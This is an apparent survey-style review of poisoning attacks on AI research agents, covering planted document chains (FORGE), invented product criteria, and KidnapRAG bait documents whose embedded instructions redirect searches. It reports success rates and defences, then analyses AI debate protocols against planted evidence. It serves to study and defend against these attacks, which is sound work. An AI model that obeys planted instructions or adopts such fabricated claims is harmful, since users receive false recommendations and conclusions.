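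### Recognising a false document and acting on it

Before using any misleading document, Zhu and colleagues asked five models with access to search to check whether its central claim was real. If the five did not unanimously classify a document as misleading, the researchers had the generating model rewrite it, and they discarded documents that still failed. Because of this selection, all five models classified all 5,933 documents in the final set as misleading. A verifier that called everything misleading would have given the same verdicts, so the result doesn't show how accurate the models would be on a mixture of true and false documents.

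Models that can identify a misleading document can still rely on it during research. Three of the five verifiers were the same models that ran the research agents. Each identified the documents as misleading when that was its only task, but the agents built on these models adopted the false conclusions in 51–81% of the tasks where they retrieved such a document. Apparently, the agents rarely checked whether a document was misleading.

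Dong and colleagues found a similar gap. Warning an agent in its prompt that some websites might be unreliable had little effect. Filtering the results with GPT-4.1-mini before the agent saw them cut successful attacks by about half, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the unreliable sites. Many of the sites it caught were not especially well disguised, so a careful attacker would probably get more through.

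When Bi and colleagues added a cautionary prompt, the share of their agents' answers favouring a fake brand fell to 29% with bare assertions, 36% with natural-looking pages and 39% with corroborated ones. The benefit varied greatly between models. Kimi-K3's rate on bare assertions fell from 37.5% to 10.9%, while GPT-5.6-sol's stayed at 33.3%. With the prompt, agents also made an average of 1.8 more searches or page visits per question and used about a quarter more tokens, and every model's answers became slightly less useful.

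The same cautionary prompt raised the share of runs in which an agent looked for and read independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. Agents given this prompt visibly took up a fake brand and then found independent evidence in only 23 runs, and in 17 of those they ended up not recommending it. These figures suggest that the main problem is how rarely agents check, since checking seems to have worked fairly well when it happened. Bi and colleagues instead conclude that checking rarely leads an agent to drop a claim it has already taken up. However, 23 runs are too few to be confident, especially as only three of them involved corroborated pages.

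Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, which had adoption rates of 60–76% without them, depending on the model. Instructing it to treat retrieved claims as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported them lowered adoption to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim instead lowered it to 20–58%. Using both defences worked best with DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, with a lowest rate of 15%, but left adoption at 62% with Intern-S1-Pro, slightly worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same polluted collection as the original agent, so it could find the misleading documents again and take them as confirmation.

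Zhang and colleagues found that WARP's planted text was, if anything, more fluent than genuine forum comments, so a filter for improbable text would tend to remove the genuine comments instead. Comparing finished reports did not expose the attack either. A report containing the invented name was very similar to the clean report on the same question, and more similar than clean reports on the same topic were to one another. That baseline is weak because it mostly compares answers to different questions, and comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been better.

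Blocking user-generated sites altogether stops the attack, though an attacker could still use an editable site that is not on the blocklist. Zhang and colleagues say that blocking makes reports worse, but Co-STORM's score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point quality scale. They argue that automatic scores miss the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible for a question about local restaurants. For a medical question, many people would accept that loss to stop the attack.

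### Comparing the rates

Even when an agent has certainly received the planted material, the four main studies count different things:

| Study | Planted material | What counts as success | Measured over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Up to three documents styled as papers | Report endorses a false conclusion | Tasks where the agent retrieved a document | 51–81% |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 13 words on one page | Report mentions an invented name | Runs where the agent received the text | 38–51% |
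| Bi and colleagues | About five pages per brand | Answer favours an invented brand | Runs where the agent encountered the brand | 27–69% |
| Dong and colleagues | One website beside five real results | Answer shows the harm planned for that test | All tests | 4.6–90.5% |

The ranges cover different agents and models, all tested without defences. For Bi and colleagues, they also cover the three kinds of page. WARP's rates would be lower under Zhu and colleagues' stricter definition. However, WARP also used far less planted text, which would tend to lower its rates. In one test on the Comcast topic, lengthening the planted text from about 13 words to about 21 raised the share of exposed Co-STORM reports that mentioned the invented name from 72% to 100%.

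It is harder to assess how much contradicting evidence would protect a research agent, because none of the four teams varied it on its own. No other source contradicted the invented names in WARP or the invented brands in HAE-GEO. Some of the conclusions that Zhu and colleagues tested conflicted with authoritative evidence, while others, such as the new feature in the chemistry program, described something that a careful search could show didn't exist. Dong and colleagues set their cases after the models' training data ended, so the models had to rely on search results for recent facts. The effect of timing suggests that contradicting evidence helps, since an agent that continues its research has more chances to find it.

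Dong and colleagues' test selection also raised the success rates. They kept a case only if the planted site misled Qwen3-8B, a small model that had to answer safely without the site. This removed tests that could never work, but also those in which the site failed to mislead even a weak model. When the researchers built cases that could mislead the stronger GPT-5-mini, success rates against other models rose further. The 90.5% figure is therefore best used to compare systems on the same tests, not to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen bad website would succeed.

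Failure rates on those tests varied widely between models. With the same freedom to search, GPT-4.1-mini failed 77.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 4.6%. Models that reason before answering generally did better. Bi and colleagues likewise found that Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B favoured fake brands less often with reasoning switched on, by 9 to 20 points. But even capable models can be misled. Without the cautionary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol favoured a fake brand in about half of the runs where they encountered one with apparent corroboration. Of the three models Zhu and colleagues tested, the most capable overall was not the least likely to adopt a false conclusion.

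Turning any of these rates into a real-world risk would require knowing how often agents meet misleading pages. Dong and colleagues examined 8,933 highly ranked search results for typical questions and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. If such sites were spread evenly and independently across searches, an agent that retrieved 28 pages, about as many as STORM, would encounter at least one with probability

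1 − 0.957²⁸ ≈ 0.71.

Most of those pages would not contain a false claim relevant to the report, and few would be as carefully written as the documents in these experiments. But ordinary search results can mislead a model even without an attacker. Dong and colleagues asked a small model 1,000 health questions with and without search. Its yes-or-no answer changed with search in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

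## How a planted document redirects later searches

A deep research agent chooses its next searches based on what it has read, so a planted document can lead it to search for the attacker's topic. The agent may then find more planted pages and run fewer searches for evidence against them. Exposure and adoption are then no longer separate steps, because an agent that accepts a claim while searching becomes more likely to read more text that supports it.

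### How one search leads to the next

Zhu and colleagues describe this loop with two equations. Before step t, the agent has a research state sₜ₋₁, which contains its plan, the evidence so far and its own notes. It chooses an action aₜ from that state, and the output oₜ of the action changes the state:

aₜ = π(sₜ₋₁), sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ).

Here π is how the agent chooses actions, and U is how it updates the state. A planted claim enters through oₜ when a search returns a page that contains it. Unless the agent discards the claim, every later action depends on a state that includes it.

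Even without an attacker, an agent's searches within a run tend to be similar. *ITER* (2026) examines 26,482 runs of one research agent, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts with the same embedding. Similarity averaged 0.66 between consecutive queries, 0.58 between other queries from the same run, and 0.24 between queries from different runs. Later searches also returned fewer new documents. On average, 7.6 of the top ten were new in the second search, compared with 3.9 from the eighth search onwards. A planted page that ranks well for one query is therefore likely to appear in the results for others.

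Searches can also go off course by accident, and an attacker can exploit the same tendencies. In an example from *BOUND* (2026), an agent that should be looking for Einstein reads about a related physicist, Lenard, and searches for him instead. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes agents that word every query differently but keep investigating the same aspect of a question and ignore the others. A check for repeated queries would miss this.

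### Planting a line of research

Pan and colleagues developed FORGE, an attack that targets the research plan. They tested it mainly on gpt-researcher, an open-source agent that runs an initial search, uses the results to write a list of sub-questions, and then runs a search for each one. For each of 25 research questions, they wrote five planted documents that together make an argument. The first states a widely accepted premise, the next three add steps, and the last draws the false conclusion. Later documents cite the earlier ones as if they were independent findings.

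One question was about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents claimed that the mainstream approach, magnetic fusion, had failed and that "sonofusion" was taking over. The agent added sonofusion to its plan, which made its searches more likely to return documents that discussed it. Over the whole run, 86% of the documents it retrieved were planted, and 77% of its sub-questions followed the attacker's story.

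The test made planted documents easier to retrieve than they would be on the open web, because a search engine didn't have to find them first. For every sub-question, the software added them to the genuine search results, re-ranked everything, and kept only as many documents as the search had originally returned, so planted documents still had to displace genuine ones. Pan and colleagues therefore describe their scores as an upper bound.

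Their measure, PRISM, estimates how much of a report repeats the planted material. A model extracts 30 claims from the report and ten from each planted document, and marks a report claim as infected if it matches the meaning of any planted one. Claims count for more if the researchers expect them to influence readers more. The weights are 4 for facts, 5 for recommendations, 6 for evaluations, 7 for causal explanations and 8 for framing, meaning claims that set how the reader sees the whole topic. Then

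PRISM = total weight of infected claims / total weight of all claims.

Suppose a report contains 20 factual claims, each with a weight of 4, and 10 framing claims, each with a weight of 8, for a total weight of 160. Five infected factual claims would give a score of 20/160, or 12.5%, while five infected framing claims would give 40/160, or 25%.

With five planted documents, PRISM averaged 26.4% over the 25 questions. The average was highest for questions about future trends (35.1%) and lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%), perhaps because a structured comparison leaves less room for a new story.

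A PRISM score of 26.4% doesn't mean that 26.4% of reports adopted the false conclusion, or that a quarter of each report was false. The planted documents include accepted premises, so a claim that matches them can be true. The measure is also weaker for comparing different numbers of documents, because one document supplies ten planted claims that a report could match and five supply 50.

### Swapping the plans

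More planted documents could raise PRISM by changing the plan or simply by supplying more bad evidence for each sub-question. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues saved the sub-questions from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then kept each list fixed and varied the number of planted documents that competed in the searches for it:

| Plan | One planted document in later searches | Five planted documents in later searches |
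|---|---|---|
| From a run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| From a run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the one-document plan, making five planted documents available in the later searches instead of one made no difference, probably because few of the sub-questions were about the attacker's topic. Switching to the five-document plan raised PRISM by 8.7 points even when only one planted document was available. Making all five available under that plan added another 6.7 points.

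The exact tie at 14.1% is probably partly luck. The combination of a five-document plan and five documents scored 29.5% here but 26.4% in the main experiment, so scores seem to vary by a few points between runs. The plan's effect is larger than this variation, and the growing list of planted claims can't explain it, since a longer list would also have raised the score in the top row. The 22.8% figure doesn't measure the effect of one document alone, because five documents had already shaped the plan.

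### From slanted framing to false facts

gpt-researcher can also repeat the cycle, using what it found for one sub-question to plan further searches. Pan and colleagues call the number of cycles the research depth. With three planted documents, PRISM stayed between 13% and 16% as depth increased, but the infected claims changed. Shallow reports tended to present the attacker's view openly as a way of seeing the topic, while deeper ones contained more of it as apparent fact.

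In a report on industrial policy at depth two, for example, the agent described new theories that challenged the idea of a neutral market and called such neutrality a strategic vulnerability. At depth four, it wrote that government support for industrial clusters led to a 250% increase in patents per worker. Someone looking for slanted language would be less likely to notice the second version. But a reader can try to trace a specific figure to its source, which is harder to do with a general outlook.

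The number of infected claims may also increase while the PRISM score stays steady. A framing claim has twice the weight of a factual one, so if the report's overall mix of claims stayed the same, two infected factual claims would have to replace each lost infected framing claim to keep the score steady. But the mix may have changed with depth, so the score alone can't show whether the number of infected claims increased.

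The scores in the depth experiment, 13–16%, are also well below those in the main experiment, where averaging the category results gives about 24% for three documents. The paper does not explain the difference. The shift from framing to facts is more convincing because it fits how repeated summarising removes hedges and sources from claims.

### Changing what counts as best

FORGE tries to make an agent believe a false story about its topic. Luo and colleagues studied a less direct attack, agenda seeding, which introduces a new criterion for comparing products. The planted pages contain no commands and never claim that the attacker's product is the best overall.

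The researchers built a small offline web covering 20 types of consumer product, each with five invented brands. One brand led on three of four ordinary criteria and was the correct recommendation. The attacker's target was the third-best brand. A model wrote 18 genuine-looking pages for each product type, and a second version of the web kept only six of them to represent less-discussed topics. The agent searched in three rounds, then wrote a short report with a ranking and a top pick.

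For portable power stations, the attacker invented the "Transient Load Stability Index" and published three pages on three sites:

- A buying guide agreed with mainstream reviews but added that this index was important and often overlooked. It did not mention the target product, Ampere Flow.
- A technical explainer described the index and reported that Ampere Flow led on it by a wide margin.
- A laboratory report gave test results to the same effect.

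In one run, Kimi-K3 began with general searches, which returned the guide and the explainer. In the second round, it searched for the index by name and found the laboratory report. It then ranked Ampere Flow first, even though Ampere Flow led on none of the four ordinary criteria and a rival, Wattix Grid, led on three.

Luo and colleagues compared this attack with two others that also used three pages. One praised the target directly, with statistics and expert quotations, and the other added a command to the AI to the same pages. Each row below covers 100 runs per version of the web, across three models:

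| Attack | Target picked, 18 other pages | Correct product picked, 18 other pages | Target picked, 6 other pages | Correct product picked, 6 other pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Direct promotion | 0% | 98% | 6% | 93% |
| Promotion with a command | 5% | 94% | 1% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 80% | 28% | 64% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and nearly always cited them, so exposure doesn't explain the difference. Most of the other pages favoured a different product, which contradicted the claim that the target was the best overall, but none disputed the importance of the invented index because no genuine reviewer had heard of it. The attack therefore works much like the one with the fake fitness tracker Apollo-9, except that it invents a standard for judging products instead of a product.

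Models differed mainly in how they used the invented index. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned it in every report but placed the target in the top two only 7.5% of the time, compared with 35.0% for Kimi-K3 and 48.8% for Qwen3.8-Flash. A node that reads DeepSeek's report would still receive the index and might give it more weight than DeepSeek did.

### How much the extra searches mattered

The agents searched for the invented criterion by name in 72% of runs with 18 other pages and 88% of runs with six. However, they often didn't need to, because general searches in the first round had already returned one of the attacker's pages about the criterion in 40% of runs with 18 other pages and 82% of runs with six. In 53% of runs with 18, the agents reached such a page through a later search.

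Luo and colleagues also limited two of the models to one round of searching on the larger web. The target's share of top picks fell from 12.5% to 6.2%, and the share of reports mentioning the criterion fell from 95% to 65%. Removing the buying guide but keeping the other two pages lowered the target's share from 12.5% to 10.0% on the larger web and from 27.5% to 18.8% on the smaller one. None of these differences in top picks was statistically significant. The later searches probably help the attack, but it depends more on the agent seeing the criterion at all.

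These percentages show a weakness but provide little evidence of how often the attack would work on a commercial product, because one model wrote all the pages, the search engine matched keywords, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning.

### Four defences against agenda seeding

The researchers tested four defences with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, combining the results from both versions of the web. Each figure below comes from 160 runs:

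| Defence | Target picked under attack | Correct product picked under attack | Correct product picked without attack | Tokens per run without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 10,400 |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 17,600 |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 10,300 |
| Verification prompting | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% | 10,500 |

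Injection detection uses a model to discard pages that try to command the AI. It stopped promotional pages that contained commands, but agenda seeding contains none, so against that attack the agent used 69% more tokens for no benefit. Query anchoring drops follow-up searches that seem too far from the user's question. It reduced searches for the invented criterion from 75.6% of runs to 54.4% without changing how often the target won.

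Verification prompting tells the agent to cross-check sources and distrust measures that only a few of them mention. It more than halved the target's share of top picks, and in a separate set of 20 runs with Kimi-K3, that share fell from 30% to zero. But the agents were too cautious to give a top pick in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one. Under attack, they also chose the correct product less often than with no defence. That may be acceptable when a wrong recommendation is much worse than none, but it would make the agent less useful for ordinary shopping questions.

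Luo and colleagues propose provenance tagging, which is based on why the agent ran a search. If a query depends on a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the system labels the pages it finds as having a single origin. The agent must not let criteria supported only by those pages decide its conclusion. This is because pages found by searching for an invented index will all mention that index, so their agreement is not independent evidence that it matters.

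Tagging removed eight of the 32 wrong picks and caused no new ones, but it was active in only 21.2% of attacked runs. In many others, general searches had probably already found the concept on a second site. An attacker can also put the concept on a second site. When a second buying guide on another site replaced the explainer, the target won 18.8% of the time without tagging and 17.5% with it. Counting sites is therefore a poor test of whether sources are independent, because the same person can publish on several.

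### Why anchoring worked against FORGE

Pan and colleagues had much better results with a defence they also call root-query anchoring. On ten of their 25 questions, it lowered PRISM from 38.5% to 18.3%. Rewording the questions lowered PRISM to 24.6%, retrieving more documents to 23.9%, and perplexity filtering to 29.3%. Anchoring also raised the reports' quality score from 0.50 to 0.62, while the other defences hardly changed it.

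In the FORGE version, the program repeats the user's original question in the prompt whenever the agent proposes new sub-questions or takes notes on what it has read, so the agent can judge whether a line of research still serves that question. Luo and colleagues' version instead computes the cosine similarity between each follow-up query and the original question, and automatically drops any query whose similarity falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that about 90% of follow-up queries in runs without an attack would pass.

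Queries about the invented criterion were less similar to the original question than ordinary follow-up queries were (median similarity 0.42 versus 0.60), but the two groups overlapped heavily. The similarity threshold removed 39.2% of the queries about the criterion and 9.1% of the ordinary ones. A stricter threshold would have removed many more of the useful searches. Even a perfect filter would have acted too late in runs where the agent found the attacker's pages in the first round.

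The attacks also differ in how far they take the agent from its task. Sonofusion is a side topic in a report on commercial fusion, so a reminder of the original question gives the agent some reason to leave it. A stability index sounds directly relevant to choosing a power station, so repeating the question might even encourage the agent to look it up. The FORGE defence would probably fail against agenda seeding, but nobody seems to have tested this. The poor result for the similarity filter is not evidence against the original method.

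The prompts also told the agent to cover different kinds of question, including contrasting ones, which may account for part of the improvement against FORGE. The ten questions were also unusually vulnerable, averaging 38.5% before any defence, compared with 26.4% for all 25. The defence helped on two other agents, lowering PRISM from 15.9% to 6.6% on DeerFlow and from 7.5% to 4.0% on Perplexica, but scores varied greatly between questions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write documents that stay closer to the user's question.

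Strict limits on how far an agent can change its queries could harm honest research as well. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measures how far agents move from their earlier queries when searching a document collection. On its scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median change of 0.38, while the much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano had 0.10. Better models may change their queries more for reasons unrelated to their accuracy, but *Harness-Search* (2026) offers more direct evidence that continued searching helps. Its system moves further from its initial search terms than several rival systems do. In 1,667 cases, an internal check rejected the evidence found so far and relevant documents were in fact missing. Further searching found at least one of the missing documents in 347 of those cases. An agent held too close to its first query would probably miss some of these documents.

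### Redirection by command

Unlike FORGE and agenda seeding, *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt injection to redirect an agent. The attacker plants bait documents that match the agent's queries but contain instructions to search for an invented topic. Only the attacker has written about that topic, so the attacker's next documents have no others to compete with in the search results. These documents keep the agent searching on the invented topic until it reaches a final one with instructions on what to answer.

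The attack succeeded on 23–78% of questions, depending on the dataset, agent and model. All of those tested are now fairly old. The planted documents play three roles, but the attack needs many more than three documents. The researchers planted five bait documents for each query they had observed, and several versions of each later document. Two defences that change the prompt cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 51% to 17–18% with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, but one of them made no difference with Llama 3.3.

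Redirecting searches reduced accuracy even without a final document to supply the false answer. When Choi and colleagues removed that document, the attack could no longer produce the attacker's answer, but the share of HotpotQA responses containing the correct answer still fell from 68% to 24% with one Qwen model. An attacker who only wants to prevent a correct conclusion may therefore need much less control over the agent than one who wants a specific false answer.

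### What is known about a single document

FORGE is the only one of these attacks that researchers tested with one document and no commands. Averaging its results over the five categories of question gives the following scores:

| Planted documents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average PRISM | 12.6% | 15.8% | 23.6% | 24.7% | 26.4% |

The first document accounts for nearly half of the final score. It also affected the plan, and 21.7% of the agent's sub-questions matched the planted claims, compared with 29.6% with five documents. This document was only the opening premise of the longer argument. A sub-question that follows from an accepted premise may be reasonable, so the 21.7% probably includes some harmless ones. A document designed to work alone would state the false conclusion itself and could do more damage, but Pan and colleagues did not test one.

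Merging KidnapRAG's three roles into one text cut its success rate on HotpotQA from 51% to 6% with QwQ-32B and from 39% to 12% with the Qwen model. The agents apparently needed several steps to lose track of the original question. The smallest test of agenda seeding used two pages. The buying guide could not promote the target on its own because it never names the target, but a single laboratory report could both introduce the criterion and name the winner.

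Redirection helps an attacker mainly by leading later searches to more planted pages, which a lone document cannot do. If the agent looks up an invented index and finds nothing else about it, that absence is a warning. Provenance tagging might work better here than it did against three pages, because the index would have only one source throughout. The agent may still spend its searches on the attacker's topic and never look for contradicting evidence. A document found early can affect the most searches, although Zhu and colleagues found that agents adopted false conclusions much more often from documents that arrived just before the report was written.

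A planted document can't redirect later searches in a fixed tree of summaries, because there are none. It can if the model at the root is able to open source documents, as in recursive language models, because the summaries the model has read will influence which documents it opens. If one summary repeats a planted claim, the model could open the planted document to confirm the claim and never open the documents that contradict it.

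## What a debate can check about a source

Debate gives a second model an incentive to look for documents that contradict a planted claim. With the right access, a debate could lead a judge to one false document among thousands after very little reading. The rules of debate help the judge much less in deciding whether that document is right.

### Narrowing a disagreement

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for questions too large for a judge to work through. Two AI debaters each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and the researchers say that only experiments can show whether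 this holds in a particular setting.

Their example of counting primes shows how a debate narrows a disagreement. One debater, the proponent, states how many primes there are below some very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the other debater, the challenger, points to that half. The proponent splits that half again, and they continue until one number is left. The judge has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that number is prime. For a range of a million numbers, 20 halvings are enough.

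The full argument for an answer may have thousands of branches, but a debate follows only one path through them. The judge can still learn something about the whole argument because the path was chosen by a challenger who wanted to win. If a capable challenger picked the weakest point and it held up, the rest is probably sound. This reasoning fails if the challenger is much weaker than the proponent, so Irving and colleagues want the two to be closely matched.

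### Four steps down the tree

The tree of 10,000 documents is well suited to this. Suppose the root's answer includes the claim that a drug halves the risk of stroke, and the challenger disputes it. The proponent names the one of the root's ten inputs that the claim came from, then the input to that summary, and so on. After four steps they reach a source document. A judge who read everything that the four nodes on this path had merged would read

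10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 inputs,

and the last ten would be source documents. An auditor who instead opened 40 documents at random would find a single planted one with probability 40/10,000, or 0.4%. To have an even chance, the auditor would need to open 5,000.

If the summaries are 1,000 words long, the 40 inputs come to roughly 100,000 to 150,000 tokens, compared with 60 to 110 million for the whole collection. The judge could read much less by looking only at the passages the debaters point to. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a theoretical limit on how much a judge needs to read. If a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, the judge never needs to inspect more than log(s) + 3 bits of the debate, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

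These savings depend on intact links from each claim to its source. LightRAG's combined descriptions, for example, don't identify the documents they came from, so the debaters could follow a claim only as far as the graph unless they had a separate tracing tool. The judge also has to check that each input the proponent names contains the claim.

The challenger also needs a reason to dispute one claim rather than another. If a report makes 100 claims, tracing all of them down through the hierarchy could mean reading 4,000 inputs. A challenger that has read only the root's ten summaries may see nothing wrong in them. It would have to read or search the document collection, so debate saves the judge's time but adds work for the debaters.

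### When an answer depends on many documents

A claim like "most trials found a benefit" draws on several documents. The challenger may have good reason to think it is wrong without knowing which part of the supporting argument is at fault. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains one. A quick test can show both debaters that the number is not prime. But finding a range that does contain a factor may be practically impossible, so the challenger probably picks the wrong range and loses.

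In their protocol, the challenger instead estimates the probability that each part of the argument is true. The proponent has to find a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the challenger can assign a little doubt to every part, and the proponent can't show that any one estimate is unreasonable.

This makes some true claims harder to defend. An honest proponent is sure of winning only with a stable argument, one where small changes to the probabilities of the parts cannot greatly change the probability of the conclusion. False claims lose on average even when the argument is unstable. The proved upper bound on the challenger's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each step. With a fan-in of 10, that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee has little practical use for a tree this wide.

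Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, a claim counts as true if most papers in a field are correct and support it, and the proponent says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is in fact false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly counted as support. A challenger who picks one of the supposedly supporting papers at random therefore finds a false one with probability of at least

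(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If the proponent says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the result, and the challenger would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the challenger wins immediately by showing that an argument is this sensitive to error.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d steps, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. For a tree with four layers and a ρ of 4, that is 1/256. But if every summary is right only when all ten of its inputs are right, ρ is 10 and the guaranteed probability falls to 1/10,000, the same as opening one document at random. Debate is therefore much better than an audit if the challenger knows where to look, or if the argument can tolerate some errors. Li and colleagues also proved that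 no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the judge questions and learn the answers.

One planted document cannot reverse a two-thirds majority among many papers. It is more dangerous when it is the only source for a claim. Debaters then have only one path to follow and can easily reach the document if the links are intact, but judging whether to trust it is difficult.

### Contested, uncontested and selective documents

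Debate should help most when other documents contradict the planted one. In the example with 100 contradicting documents grouped at random, the planted document has only about a 9% chance of being grouped with any of them at its first node. A challenger can search the whole collection, show the judge one of the contradicting documents beside the planted one so their original wording can be compared, and add that 99 others also contradict it.

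The judge may still choose the wrong one. CorruptRAG's texts, which call the correct answer outdated, usually succeeded even when correct texts were added alongside them. A challenger could ask for evidence of the supposed update, which no one did in those tests. Experiments with debaters who work from false documents give some idea of how often that would be enough.

When nothing in the collection contradicts the claim, as with the invented Apollo-9 fitness tracker, the challenger has no opposing passage to quote. It can only point out that the claim has a single source and argue that the question remains open. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can justify it, so this argument could win. The final report might then attribute the claim to its one source without endorsing it. But genuine new findings often appear in only one document, and a judge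 who rejected every single-source claim would reject them too.

Debaters may not dispute a claim from a planted document. Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to give the same answer, so that neither has to defend a lie. If both read the same corrupted collection and believe the planted document, they will agree and the judge will hear no objection. Requiring one of them to object would solve this, but that debater would then have to object to true claims as well. To find real evidence against an invented clinical trial, the challenger would probably need a source outside the collection, such as a trial register.

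A selective document is harder to attack directly. Suppose one reports three trials that found a benefit and omits seven that did not. If the seven are elsewhere in the collection, the challenger can dispute the root's conclusion and ask the proponent to account for all ten. Irving and colleagues say that this kind of narrowing works perfectly when the evidence combines through something as simple as addition. They are less sure about other cases, which may include trials, since trials usually differ in size and quality.

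*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows how a judge could check the selection of studies. In its example, a researcher wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The proponent follows a written plan that excludes studies with clear flaws and keeps only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks. To exclude a study as flawed, the proponent has to estimate the chance that a human would agree, say 75%. The challenger can stop the process there and send that decision to human raters. The proponent wins if the share of raters who agree is close enough to 75%.

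The same procedure would let a challenger dispute the omission of each of the seven trials. It would not help if the trials were missing from the collection, unless the challenger knew about them from elsewhere.

### What a verified quotation proves

AI debaters may invent quotations. A simple defence is to have a program look up every quotation and mark the ones that match the collection word for word. This is worth doing, but it doesn't protect against a planted document, because the quoted words really are in the collection. An accurately quoted statement may still be false, or the next sentence may qualify it.

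A debate could correctly establish what a collection of medical articles says about a drug and still give a false answer about the drug, because the articles themselves may be wrong. Irving and colleagues avoided this problem by testing debate on images of handwritten digits, where the pixels determine which digit is shown. The judge, a small neural network, saw only a few pixels that the debaters had chosen to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not change them, and the researchers warn that debate works only if what the debaters reveal cannot be a lie.

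In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. For example, someone could check a conference schedule by comparing one of its J requirements, chosen at random, with fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, this check finds it with probability at least 1/J. Matching a quotation to a planted document has no chance of exposing a false statement in that document, so twenty verified quotations are no better evidence that the document is accurate than one.

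### What the proofs assume about the evidence

Formal work on debate represents whatever the judge consults as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. In doubly-efficient debate, the protocol from the caffeine example, the oracle stands for human judgement and outside feedback such as search results. In one version, the proponent writes out a whole procedure, the challenger names a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of questions the judge must ask does not grow with the procedure's length.

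The proof guarantees that an honest debater can defend the answer the full procedure would give with the same oracle. If the search results contain a planted document, the full procedure may give a false answer, and the debate will then support it.

One version of the proof allows for some uncertainty in the oracle's answers. It assumes that

change in the final probability < K × largest change in the probability of any oracle answer.

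This rules out procedures in which tiny errors add up to a large one. But a planted document can turn the answer to one search from right to wrong, which is a change of 1. If K is 1 or more, the condition doesn't limit how far the final result can move. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras recognise this gap and leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

Debate may also fail because the two models differ in ability or because neither is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) therefore studied protocols with one AI and a judge who checks a sample of the oracle's answers. Some of these protocols require a robust computation, one whose result stays the same if a small share of the answers change. If the computation tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, one protocol needs on the order of 100 checks.

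This kind of robustness would also protect against a single planted document. If each of the 10,000 documents supplied one answer, the planted document's answer would be only 0.01% of the total. But a layered synthesis isn't robust in this sense when it reports a claim that appears in only one document, because changing that document changes the result.

The judge's own errors create a similar problem. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) sets out a separate assumption that the full computation would be safe even if the humans it consults make systematic mistakes. The commenter Wei Dai objected that researchers can't measure the error rate on questions they have no reliable answers to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open question whether debaters could block questions that exploit human bias. A planted document that borrows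 the authority of a respected institution could exploit such a bias.

### Where to hold the debate

No published work appears to compare debates at different points in a tree. A debate at every node of the running example would mean 1,111 debates, 1,000 of them in the first layer. Debaters in that layer could read the original documents and challenge a summary that dropped a hedge or stated one company's explanation as fact. They would be much less likely to discover that a document was false, because the documents that contradict it would usually be in other groups.

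Small improvements at every node could add up. If debate lowered a false claim's chance of surviving each merge from 0.8 to 0.6, its chance of reaching the root's answer after four merges would fall from 0.41 to 0.13. But debate might have the opposite effect on a planted claim that no other source contests. A debater could win by pointing out that the summary had omitted the claim, which would look like a striking and relevant finding, and so help it move up the tree.

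A single debate at the root takes less compute than a debate at every node, and it can focus on the claims that matter to the answer. But debaters that can read only the root's ten summaries can't recover evidence that earlier nodes left out, so they need access to the full collection and the links down to it. With that access, one debate at the root would probably catch more false claims than 1,111 debates between models that can each read only ten inputs. Checks at the lower nodes would still help preserve hedges and sources.

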